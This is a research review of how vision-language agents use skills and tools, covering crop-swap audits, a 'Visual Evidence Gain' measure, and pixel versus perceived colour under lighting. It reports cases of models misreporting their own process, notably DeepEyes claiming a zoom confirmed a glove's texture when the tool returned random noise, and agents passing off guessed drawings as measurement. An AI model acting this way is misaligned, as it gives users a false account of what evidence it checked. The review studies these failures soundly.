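SkillsBench supplies only skills chosen for the task, while an ordinary user may have dozens installed. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to run each task under three conditions: with no skill, with skills a person has selected, and with a whole library from which the agent must choose. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much skills can contribute, and comparing the last two shows how much the agent loses by having to find them itself.

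Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks with no skill, 60% when given selected skills, and 52% when it must search the library itself. The skills can add 20 points, but the agent loses 8 of those in the search. Better skill names or a better search could recover the 8 points, but only better skills, or agents that use them better, could raise the 20-point gain.

Dong and colleagues have not yet published results. Their breakdown of losses also hides the loss that occurs when an agent selects a skill but ignores it. A fourth condition with the skill's full text in the prompt would help reveal this loss. One of their first four tasks involves measuring clusters of cells in three-dimensional microscope images, which is closer to visual checking than most work in this area.

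### Why skills work and when they fail

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 528 matched sets of runs on coding and other computer tasks. In each set, one agent had no guidance, one had a cleaned-up record of earlier runs, and one had a skill written from those same runs. A language model labelled what the guidance had changed. In 65.7% of the runs with a skill, the skill mainly gave the agent a procedure, such as an order of steps or a plan for testing. It supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. A skill that tells an agent to sample pixels also supplies a procedure, since the model already knows how to write the code.

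The success rates were 59.1% with no guidance, 55.9% with the record and 61.9% with the skill. The skill's average gain of 2.8 points over no guidance could easily be chance, but the material a skill was written from had a large effect. Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested two agents on three benchmarks. Skills written only from successful runs raised the success rate in all six combinations, by 11 to 29 points, and skills written only from failed runs lowered it in all six.

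The writer also needed to be told which runs had succeeded. In one test with three successful runs and two failures, the agent using the resulting skill succeeded 74.6% of the time when the writer was given the outcomes and 40.0% when it was not. Without any guidance, the agent scored 50.0%. For visual tasks, this means someone has to supply correct answers before an agent's past runs can become a reliable skill, because an agent that misreads a gauge can leave as tidy a record as one that reads it correctly.

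In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored it. Skills reduced failures in setting up the software environment from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but cases in which an agent checked its work without running it only fell from 12.5% to 11.7%. Checking work without running it is the closest parallel to inspecting an image by eye when the agent could measure it. These results suggest that a skill can improve how an agent works without making it test the result.

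### From running code to looking at images

Agents probably also have to notice and open a skill when they answer visual questions, and they may well do so less often than the opening rates in the table suggest. A coding agent has to read files and run commands to do its job, so it has many chances to notice that a skill applies, whereas an agent given a photograph can answer on its first turn.

The other important difference is feedback. A program that fails often produces an error message, which may prompt the agent to return to the skill. An agent that misreads an image at a glance gets no such signal, so it has no obvious reason to look again.

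Coding agents also make mistakes that produce no error message. Li and colleagues classed 88% of the failures in runs with skills as failed verification, not timeouts or execution errors. Skills can prevent some of these mistakes. In the runs that Jiang, Huang and colleagues labelled, output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2% with skills. But an agent can compare a file with a written specification much more easily than it can tell whether it has misjudged a needle.

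A visual skill can provide some of the missing feedback by including its own tests. In a SkillsBench task on measuring vital signs by radar, the curated skill checked its result with a second method. The model-written version left out that check and set such loose limits on plausible values that it accepted an implausible one.

A range test would catch a gauge reading of 12 bar on a dial that stops at 10, but not a reading of 5.2 when the needle is at 6.4. To catch the second error, the skill could have the agent draw a line on the photograph at the measured needle position and compare it with the real needle.

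## When an agent does call a tool, does the result decide the answer?

An agent can follow a skill up to cropping the dial and still answer from its first impression. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens by changing what the tool returned and measuring the effect on the answer. They audited six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks that depend on fine detail. Five of the models use a fixed crop-and-zoom tool, and the sixth, Thyme, writes Python to do the same job.

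A tool call can affect an answer both through what the crop shows and through the call itself. For example, a model that has just written that it will zoom in on a glove to confirm that it is rubber may become more confident in that answer regardless of what the crop shows.

### Replacing every crop

The audit's first intervention switches the tools off and gives the model a system prompt that doesn't mention them. The second leaves the tools on but replaces every crop the model requests with one of the same shape from a random place in the same image. The table shows accuracy on the 191 questions in V\*.

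| Model | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Random-crop runs that hit the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes made about one tool call per question, but giving it random crops changed its score by only one question. In one run, it wrote that it would zoom in on a glove to confirm the material. The tool returned random coloured noise, and DeepEyes wrote that the glove had "a smooth, pliable texture" and answered "rubber". The original photograph was still in its context, so the description may have come from there, but DeepEyes presented it as confirmation from zooming in.

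The result for Thyme is much weaker evidence, because Thyme called a tool on only about one question in ten. Random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's accuracy only slightly on V\*, but on MME-RealWorld-Lite they lowered it from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored without tools.

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models often detected that the crop was not the one they had requested and tried again. Mini-o3's calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and many runs reached the 12-call limit without an answer, which counts as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, requiring an answer at the limit. Accuracy recovered to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only to 36.6% for Mini-o3.

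The loss of useful evidence, which Wang and colleagues infer from the remaining drop, can explain only part of it, because all three models did better with no tools than with irrelevant crops. Qwen3-VL-8B fell 18.1 points, from 91.1% to 73.0%. Removing its crops altogether would have lowered its score by 6.9 points, so the other 11.2 must come from harm done by the irrelevant crops. For Mini-o3, the same calculation gives 5.5 points of lost benefit and 45.7 points of harm. The drops show that these models respond to what the tool returns, but they are much larger than the benefit the real crops had provided.

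A plausible but wrong result can reduce accuracy more than an obvious failure. When the tool returned a black rectangle, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score when the tool returned random crops. In one of the black-rectangle runs, it produced an apology for "the technical issue with the image display" and answered from the original photograph. Mini-o3 did not benefit in this way and scored 13.6% with black rectangles.

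### Replacing one crop

Random crops also change what the model does next, so the third intervention replaces a single crop and keeps everything before it unchanged. Wang and colleagues stop the run, add the marker that introduces an answer, and read the probability the model assigns to each option. The gap g is the probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if the model assigns 45% to the right option and 25% to the most probable wrong one, g is 0.20.

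They measure the gap before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with an irrelevant crop from elsewhere in the image, averaging over three irrelevant crops. Visual Evidence Gain is the rise after the real crop minus the rise after the irrelevant one:

Visual Evidence Gain = (g_real − g_before) − (g_irrelevant − g_before)

Suppose the gap is 0.20 before the call, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.55 after an irrelevant one. The gap rises by 0.50 after the real crop and by 0.35 after the irrelevant one, so the act of calling accounts for 0.35 of the rise and the visual evidence for the remaining 0.15. Someone who compared only the gap before the call with the gap after the real crop would attribute all 0.50 to the crop, more than three times its real contribution.

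The table gives the averages per call on V\* for the three models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely.

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Rise after an irrelevant crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Visual Evidence Gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls made with a gap already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Visual Evidence Gain of the other calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

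For DeepEyes, 87% of the rise occurred even when the crop was irrelevant. Some of this may come from the method. The measurement before the call interrupts the model where it would normally request a crop, and its preferences may be unusually unsettled at that point. This would not affect Visual Evidence Gain, because the measurement before the call cancels out of the formula.

Qwen3-VL-8B shows nearly the opposite pattern. Irrelevant crops did not help it on average, and real crops helped a great deal when it was still unsure. But it made almost two thirds of its calls when it already strongly preferred the right answer, and those calls contributed almost nothing. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the average Visual Evidence Gain was −0.20, meaning that real crops pushed it towards the wrong option more than irrelevant ones did.

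Mini-o3's gain varied widely between calls. The most useful crop in each run had an average gain of 0.19, but the average gain per call fell from 0.10 for the first call to 0.01 from the fourth onwards. In a larger set of 1,528 runs, Mini-o3 was most accurate when it made three calls (78.2%). Longer runs probably contain harder questions, so this doesn't prove that the extra calls lowered accuracy.

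### Which runs produced the gain?

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort runs into four groups. Runs in the first group contain no tool calls. In "calling without looking", either the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop raised it by at least 0.01 more than an irrelevant crop did. In "looking without planning", at least one crop helped, but the model either kept calling tools after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up all its calls. The remaining runs are "calibrated", meaning a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

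The table shows the share of V\* runs in each group. The last two columns give the change in accuracy from having tools, in percentage points, and how much of that change came from calibrated runs.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain | Gain from calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
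| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

Each group's contribution to the overall gain is its share of runs multiplied by the difference tools made within it. Calibrated runs made up 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs, or about 40 of 191, and their accuracy was 36.2 points higher with tools, so they contributed about 7.6 points. The other groups together lost about 0.7 points, which left an overall gain of 6.9. On HR-Bench-4K, another benchmark with 800 questions, calibrated runs made up only 10.1% of the total but contributed 4.4 of the 5.0 points gained. The pattern is weaker for Mini-o3, where 1.9 of the 5.5 points gained on V\* came from runs labelled as calling without looking.

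The gains are concentrated in calibrated runs partly by definition, since a run counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards the right answer. The more informative finding is that so few runs qualified, even though nearly all runs included a tool call.

The name "calling without looking" is also slightly misleading, because the group includes runs in which the model did look at a crop and the crop pushed it towards a wrong answer. These runs can only be a small part of the group for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had about 135 runs in the group but gave only about 17 wrong answers on V\*.

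More seriously, the test can miss checks that only confirm a correct first impression, as can the reward that Peng and colleagues designed. An irrelevant crop gives an already confident model no reason to change its answer, but a crop that clearly showed something else might have changed it. The written reasoning suggests it might not have, since the models had committed to their final answer before the call in about 58% of these runs, compared with 28% of calibrated runs. An experimenter could settle this by returning an edited crop in which, for example, the glove is clearly leather.

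The audit covers only small open models and crops. Measuring Visual Evidence Gain requires the probabilities of the model's next words, which the developers of o3 and o4-mini do not provide. Swapping every crop is simpler and requires only control over what the tool returns, so researchers could do it with a commercial model too.

### Showing the model the right place

An agent can ignore a crop because it cropped the wrong place. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation by preparing the views themselves. Their PriVE-Bench contains 1,469 images altered to contradict a familiar expectation, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings. Each prompt includes a reminder of what is usual before the question about what the picture shows, which makes the test harder than an ordinary question.

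GPT-5 correctly answered 78.3% of questions about the original images and 46.7% of those about the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Both models gave the usual but wrong answer on about 51% of the altered images, which accounts for nearly all their errors on those images.

In PriVE-Tools, the second part of the study, the model also receives a prepared view of the relevant region. This may be a crop, a box or outline drawn on the image, or a panel showing an enlarged view beside the full picture. The views contain no labels, and the question stays the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the altered image alone.

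| Models | Crop | Panel with enlarged view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Average of six open models | −3.6 | −3.0 |

Even with the crop, GPT-5 gave the habitual answer almost half the time. The open models, from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, did slightly worse on average when shown where to look. For InternVL3.5-38B, the crop reduced habitual answers by 2.8 points, but unclear answers rose by 8.5 points and accuracy fell by 5.7.

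The benefit also depended on the type of question. Crops helped most with questions about altered features of common objects, raising accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across all eight models. They lowered accuracy on counting questions by 3.1 points.

Another part of the benchmark uses brain scans in which Sun and colleagues replaced the tumour with the same region from a different type of scan. Drawing an outline around the tumour raised the two commercial models' accuracy by 14.3 points. An outline adds no visual detail, so the models must already have had enough detail to do better, and the outline helped them use it.

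In these experiments, Sun and colleagues did not show the models an equally large crop of an irrelevant region, which is the control that makes the causal audit persuasive. Some of Claude's gain could therefore come from the hint that something in the picture deserves attention. The models also did not request the views, and an agent that requests a crop to settle a particular doubt might use it better.

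### Tool calls that return nothing

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* and argue that models may not need the returned image at all. They attribute most of the benefit to the text a model writes when it calls a tool, which they call a scaffold. This text states where to look and what to look for.

Two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B were trained on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One copy received the images that its tools returned. The other, called TextCall, received only the words "[Image output skipped]", both in training and in the test. Training TextCall without the images avoids a weakness of swapping crops only at test time, which gives a useless image to a model trained on useful ones.

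The two copies scored almost the same on V\*, 78.53% with images and 78.01% without. Averaged over six benchmarks, TextCall scored 71.23%, which was 1.39 points higher, and it answered 29% faster on V\*. So for this model and these examples, the returned images did not improve accuracy enough to justify the extra time.

Using tools brought little benefit, so it doesn't follow that the scaffold accounts for that benefit. The original model, answering directly and without this training, scored 80.63% on V\*. Its six scores average 73.9%, higher than the average for either trained copy. Shao and colleagues measure improvement mainly against the original model running in the agent loop, which it hadn't been trained for and where it scored 62.83% on V\*.

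One of Shao and colleagues' control experiments also suggests direct answering. They trained a version on 9,500 examples in which the reasoning and code were blank, leaving only the empty form of a tool call. It averaged 71.63% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.13% for the version with the full scaffold, and scored higher than that version on V\*. They explain that the blank version falls back on answering directly. Direct answering could also account for much of TextCall's score.

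Shao and colleagues' strongest evidence for the scaffold comes from testing Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 of the training questions. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the original image, 73.1% with the scaffold but no image, and 79.4% with both. But a model that had seen the image wrote the scaffold, and its reasoning can describe what it saw. Shao and colleagues checked that the final answer rarely appeared in the scaffold's code, but they do not report the same check for the reasoning. The comparison also uses the original image, not the returned crop. Still, the results suggest that the text often contains much of the information needed for an answer before any tool result arrives.

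They also found that shuffling the crop coordinates in the training examples made no difference on average. The models in that experiment answered directly when tested, so the result does not mean an agent can crop anywhere and do equally well.

The audit shows that returned crops can affect a model's answers if it has learned to use them. Tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on V\* by 6.9 points, and irrelevant crops did not help it the way real ones did. Shao and colleagues left Qwen3-VL out of their main comparison because its earlier training included visual tools.

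Tools that return more than a crop may also matter more. In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with tools, including one that returns a depth map, which shows how far away each part of a scene is. On CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.20%, compared with 72.90% for one trained to reason only in text. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the difference was less than one percentage point. The models with tools were also first trained on worked examples, so the depth maps alone may not explain the gain.

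### Trusting a tool too much

The opposite mistake is to accept whatever the tool returns. Zhu and colleagues describe a VTC-Bench case in which the agent glanced at an intermediate result and adopted it as the answer without comparing it with the original image, so it missed the correct target. In the taxi run whose pixel reading was blue, by contrast, the agent's answer contradicted the result.

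In another VTC-Bench case, the agent used tools to draw circles and lines at positions it had guessed by eye, without measuring any coordinates, and then based its answer on those guesses. Such a drawing only repeats the agent's first impression in a more precise-looking form, though it looks like evidence. Zhu and colleagues present these as typical failures but don't say how often each occurs.

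How far an agent should trust a result depends on how the tool produced it. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent the output of programs they had already tested, overruling the program usually did harm. A pixel average from a box the agent placed by eye deserves more suspicion.

### More calls or more checks?

DeepEyes called a tool in about 81% of its runs on V\*, but only 7.9% were calibrated. Mini-o3 called tools only somewhat more often, in about 90% of its runs, yet 45.0% of its runs were calibrated. If an injected skill made DeepEyes call a tool in every run, and the new calls were as useful as the old ones, its tool-call rate would rise by about 19 points, but only about 2 more runs in 100 would be calibrated.

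TextCall is a more extreme example. After reinforcement learning, it still called tools on about 75% of questions across the six benchmarks, although no call had ever returned an image. The matched model that did receive images had stopped calling tools. A reader who compared only their tool-call rates could wrongly conclude that TextCall inspected its images far more carefully.

Telling the agent exactly which operations to use does not solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues put a reference sequence of tool calls for each question in the prompt, which is more specific than any general skill. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B made only limited gains, and DeepEyes hardly improved. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to weak multi-step reasoning. The audit suggests that DeepEyes may also have improved so little because it makes little use of tool results.

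Researchers could test whether a skill increases checking by running the agent with and without it, and replacing the tool's real results with irrelevant ones in both conditions. Suppose that without the skill, accuracy is 60% with real results and 57% with irrelevant ones, and that with the skill, it is 68% and 66%. The skill has raised accuracy by 8 points, but the agent depends on the tool's results no more than before, so the improvement must come mainly from something else, such as better reasoning about the original picture. If accuracy with the skill instead fell from 68% to 50% when the results were irrelevant, the results would clearly be influencing the answers, though some of that drop could be harm from misleading results, as it was for Mini-o3.

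For an agent that measures colours, the tool's result could be swapped for a false reading, as suggested for the taxi run. XSkill's published experiments include no such swap, so they cannot show how many of the additional code calls were checks.

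## Is a pixel reading the right answer to a question about colour?

Even when a tool's result decides the answer, the tool may have measured the wrong thing. Code that samples pixels returns the colour values stored in the image file. Someone who asks "What colour is it?" may want that stored value, for example to match the background of a logo. More often they want either the surface colour, which is the colour of the object's paint, dye or material regardless of the lighting, or the reported colour, which is the word most people would use when they look at the picture.

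The pixel values and the colour people see usually agree for a flat logo but can differ in a photograph. In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) filtered photographs dominated by one colour so that no pixel remained in that colour's range. In one example, people see an athlete's uniform as red although the picture contains no red pixels. Code that sampled the uniform would correctly return a grey or a yellowish green, which is not what most people asking about the uniform want to know.

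### How people discount the lighting

The light that a camera records from a surface depends on both the lighting and the surface. In a simplified model, for each of the red, green and blue channels,

recorded light = light falling on the surface × share that the surface reflects

A pixel's value depends on both the colour of the surface and the colour of the light falling on it, and the image records only the combined result. A white shirt under orange light and an orange shirt under white light can therefore produce the same pixel values, and no calculation on those pixels alone can tell them apart.

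People can usually recognise an object's colour when the light changes because they also use the surroundings, an ability psychologists call colour constancy. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj tested this in ordinary office rooms (*Color constancy in real-world settings*, 2024). Sixteen people brought familiar objects, such as a green scarf, which the experimenters then took away. The participants picked the best match for their object from 1,600 colour chips, first in one kind of light and then in others, with coloured filters over the windows. They averaged 93.9% on a scale where 0% means matching the light that reaches the eye and 100% means always choosing the same chip. In nine out of ten cases they chose the same chip as in plain daylight or one right next to it.

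Constancy is much weaker for flat patches simulated on small screens, where Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite values of 13% to 50%. Constancy also depends on the instructions. People show little of it when they are asked to make two patches appear the same, and more when they are asked to make them look as if they came from the same paper. In *Human color constancy in cast shadows*, the experimenters explained the criterion and set practice trials because most participants were new to the task.

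A person looking at a photograph may therefore report a colour between the stored value and the surface colour. People can also disagree, as in 2015, when some saw a photographed dress as blue and black and others saw it as white and gold.

### A white shirt that measures orange

Suppose a white shirt hangs under a warm lamp and its pixels average (230, 170, 110). The formula used for the taxi gives a hue of 60 × (170 − 110)/(230 − 110), or 30 degrees, which is orange. The saturation is 0.52, too high to dismiss as a slight tint. A simple pixel rule would therefore replace a correct first impression, "white", with "orange", which is wrong but looks more precise.

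The agent can correct for the lighting if something of known colour is nearby. If a white wall beside the shirt reads (235, 174, 112), dividing the shirt's values by the wall's gives (0.98, 0.98, 0.98). The shirt reflects all three channels about equally, and almost as well as the wall, so it is white. If the wall had read (240, 240, 240), the ratios would have been (0.96, 0.71, 0.46), and the shirt really would be orange.

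The division works because the same light falls on both surfaces, so its effect cancels out. Human vision may do something similar. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) reviews experiments in which people judged surface colours reliably but were poor at judging the colour of the light. It also cites evidence that the ratios between the eye's responses to neighbouring surfaces stay nearly constant when the light changes.

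The wall must be in the same light as the shirt, and the agent must know that the wall is white, which it cannot tell from the pixels. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so code that needs an exact colour should convert both surfaces' values to linear light before dividing the shirt's by the wall's. The published taxi measurements include no such white reference.

### A purple that is nowhere in the picture

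Averaging can produce a colour that no pixel has. Suppose the agent's box lies half on a red panel, (200, 30, 30), and half on a blue one, (30, 30, 200). The mean is (115, 30, 115), with a hue of 300 degrees, so the code reports purple.

A median, the middle value when the pixels are sorted, is less affected than a mean by a small amount of contamination. If red fills 60% of the box, the mean is (132, 30, 98), which is far from either panel's colour, but the median of each channel gives (200, 30, 30), exactly the red panel's colour. At an even split, though, the median is halfway between the two values and gives the same false purple as the mean. With equal areas of red, green and blue, the median of every channel would be 30, which is nearly black.

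Clustering avoids this by grouping similar pixels and reporting each group's colour and share. Here it would return half red and half blue. This would show that the box covers two surfaces, and the agent would have to look at the picture again to decide which one the question is about.

Even a box on a single surface may not give the colour people report if the surface is uneven. Zhang and Motoyoshi (2023), in *Perceiving the representative surface color of real-world materials*, showed ten people 120 images of surfaces such as grass, fabric and stone. They adjusted a plain patch to match the colour they would give in daily life if asked, "what color is it?" For almost every image, they chose a lighter and more saturated colour than the pixel average. For 36% of the images, the chosen colour was more saturated than any pixel in the image. The best simple predictor was the colour of the brightest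 point, excluding extreme highlights, with its saturation increased. An average over a lawn includes the dark gaps between the blades, so it tends to be duller than the green people would name.

### A sounder procedure

These examples suggest what a skill for colour questions should tell an agent to do:

1. State whether the question is about the stored value, the surface colour or the colour people would report.
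2. Find the object by eye and mark a tight region inside its outline before reading any colour, leaving out edges, lettering and highlights.
3. Cluster the pixels. If one group dominates, take its median. If there are two large groups, return to the picture.
4. For a surface colour, measure something white or grey in the same light and divide by it. If there is nothing suitable, say that the reading is uncorrected.

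In one kind of task in *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), a coloured film with 70% opacity covers the middle of a paint swatch, and the model must report the swatch's own RGB values to within 10 levels per channel. A grey swatch of (200, 200, 200) under a film of (250, 120, 20) would appear orange, at (235, 144, 74), because the visible colour is 0.7 × film + 0.3 × swatch. Even an accurate reading from the middle would therefore give the wrong answer, but the model can read the right values from the top or bottom of the swatch, which the film doesn't cover.

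### How well models judge colour by eye

How much a measurement should count against a first impression also depends on how good the impression is. Several studies have tested this, mostly on models that are now old.

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) gave six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters plain images of a single colour. On 111 typical examples of basic colours, the models' names matched human ones 83% to 100% of the time. On a fuller set of 330 colours, which includes duller and in-between shades, they matched the predictions of two computational models of human naming only 64% to 83% of the time. In the main experiment, each model named each of 957 colours 100 times. About two thirds of all answers used one of 21 names, and some models called a wide range of blues "blue". The images have no objects or lighting,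 so the experiments don't test colour constancy.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, compared 32 models with people on a broader set of tasks:

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object's colour, or saying which colours are present | 82.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the colour code of a plain image | 63.5% | not tested |
| Comparing colours in possible illusions | 50.5% | 63.0% |

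A program can read the exact colour code of a plain image, so measuring has a clear advantage there. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on the illusions from 50.5% to 44.1%. Liang and colleagues found that longer reasoning could make models focus on the misleading surroundings instead of comparing the two colours. The human scores come from only three people, who each answered 50 questions per task.

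Vision-language models also had trouble recognising that an object's colour, size or shape stayed the same as conditions changed. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on this. Mean accuracy was 58.8% for colour and 72.3% for shape. A model with ten times as many parameters scored on average about 10 points higher on colour, but parameter count explained only about a tenth of the variation between models.

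Older models also gave similar answers whether they were asked about pixel values or perceived colour. Mao and colleagues asked about their filtered photographs once "based on pixel values" and once "based on human perception". LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, gave the human answer 67.8% of the time when asked about pixels and 64.6% when asked about perception. After training on both kinds of question, it gave the human answer 24.3% of the time for pixels and 82.3% for perception. Specifying which one is meant in the prompt is therefore useful only with a model that can act on the distinction.

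### Results from 2026

Newer models do respond to the wording of the question. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, without tools, on new drawings of 25 classic illusions, several of which involve colour or lightness. When asked about the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time and Haiku 3% to 13%, depending on whether it was allowed to think first. When asked how the picture looked, the models did give the illusory answer, and they gave it 71% to 89% of the time even after the prompt had stated the truth.

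The near-perfect scores on physical facts may partly reflect the models recognising the figures. The compared parts were always identical in the illusion drawings, so a model that recognised an illusion could answer "same" without comparing them. Watanabe showed that the models could detect real differences of 10%, but tested this only in control drawings without the misleading elements. A stricter test would include illusion drawings in which the compared parts really differ.

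Multimodal models still have difficulty naming colours under changing light. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even in neutral daylight, each model gave the reference name for only two or three of eight colour patches. But the reference names come from a formula and there is no human comparison, so a person may accept some of the names that didn't match.

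The same models were good at noticing a colour cast. Five of the eight picked the correctly balanced image in all 24 pairs. They were less reliable at estimating colour temperature, a scale that runs from orange to bluish light. GPT-5.4's average error nearly doubled, from 715 to 1,417 kelvin, when random patches replaced a standard test chart. An agent may therefore be able to tell by eye that a photograph needs correcting, but it should measure a reference to find out by how much.

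Other recent results are mixed. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) found that every reasoning model tested was markedly weak on colour illusions. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) asked models and people which of two objects was made of the same material as a third. When the lighting differed, the open model Qwen3.8-27B was right 79.9% of the time and people were right 77.3% of the time. That test concerns gloss and metallic appearance, so it is only indirect evidence about colour.

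### When should the measurement win?

Pixel checks help most with questions about the values stored in an image. In *TIR-Bench*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected 100 ColorBench questions that seemed to require code, such as calculating how much of an image is a certain colour. With a code interpreter, o3's accuracy rose from 36% to 55% and o4-mini's from 39% to 53%. Random guessing would score 28%. On another task, estimating how much of a picture an object fills, o3 scored 34.2% without code and 31.7% with it. Counting pixels is easy, but the model must first identify which pixels belong to the object.

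An agent should trust a pixel measurement over its visual impression when the question is whether two patches are identical, what a colour's code is, or how much of an image a colour covers. It can also do so for the colour of a surface if the region is clean, the reading is well inside one colour category, and a reference has ruled out or corrected a colour cast. In that case, the measurement is better evidence than a glance at a small patch.

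The visual impression is a better guide than the pixel reading when the light is strongly coloured and there is no reference, or when the agent can't separate the object from its surroundings. It also deserves more weight when the question is what people would call the colour, since the whole scene affects their answer. As in the taxi case, a dark or greyish reading is weak evidence either way. If the impression and the reading disagree, the agent should look for the cause, such as a lamp, a reflection or a misplaced box, before choosing between them.

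In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI sampled pixels an average of 17.1 times per task but opened the image itself in fewer than 2% of tasks. An agent that works this way could measure the shirt under the lamp many times and still call it orange, so telling every agent to measure more would not be the right remedy.
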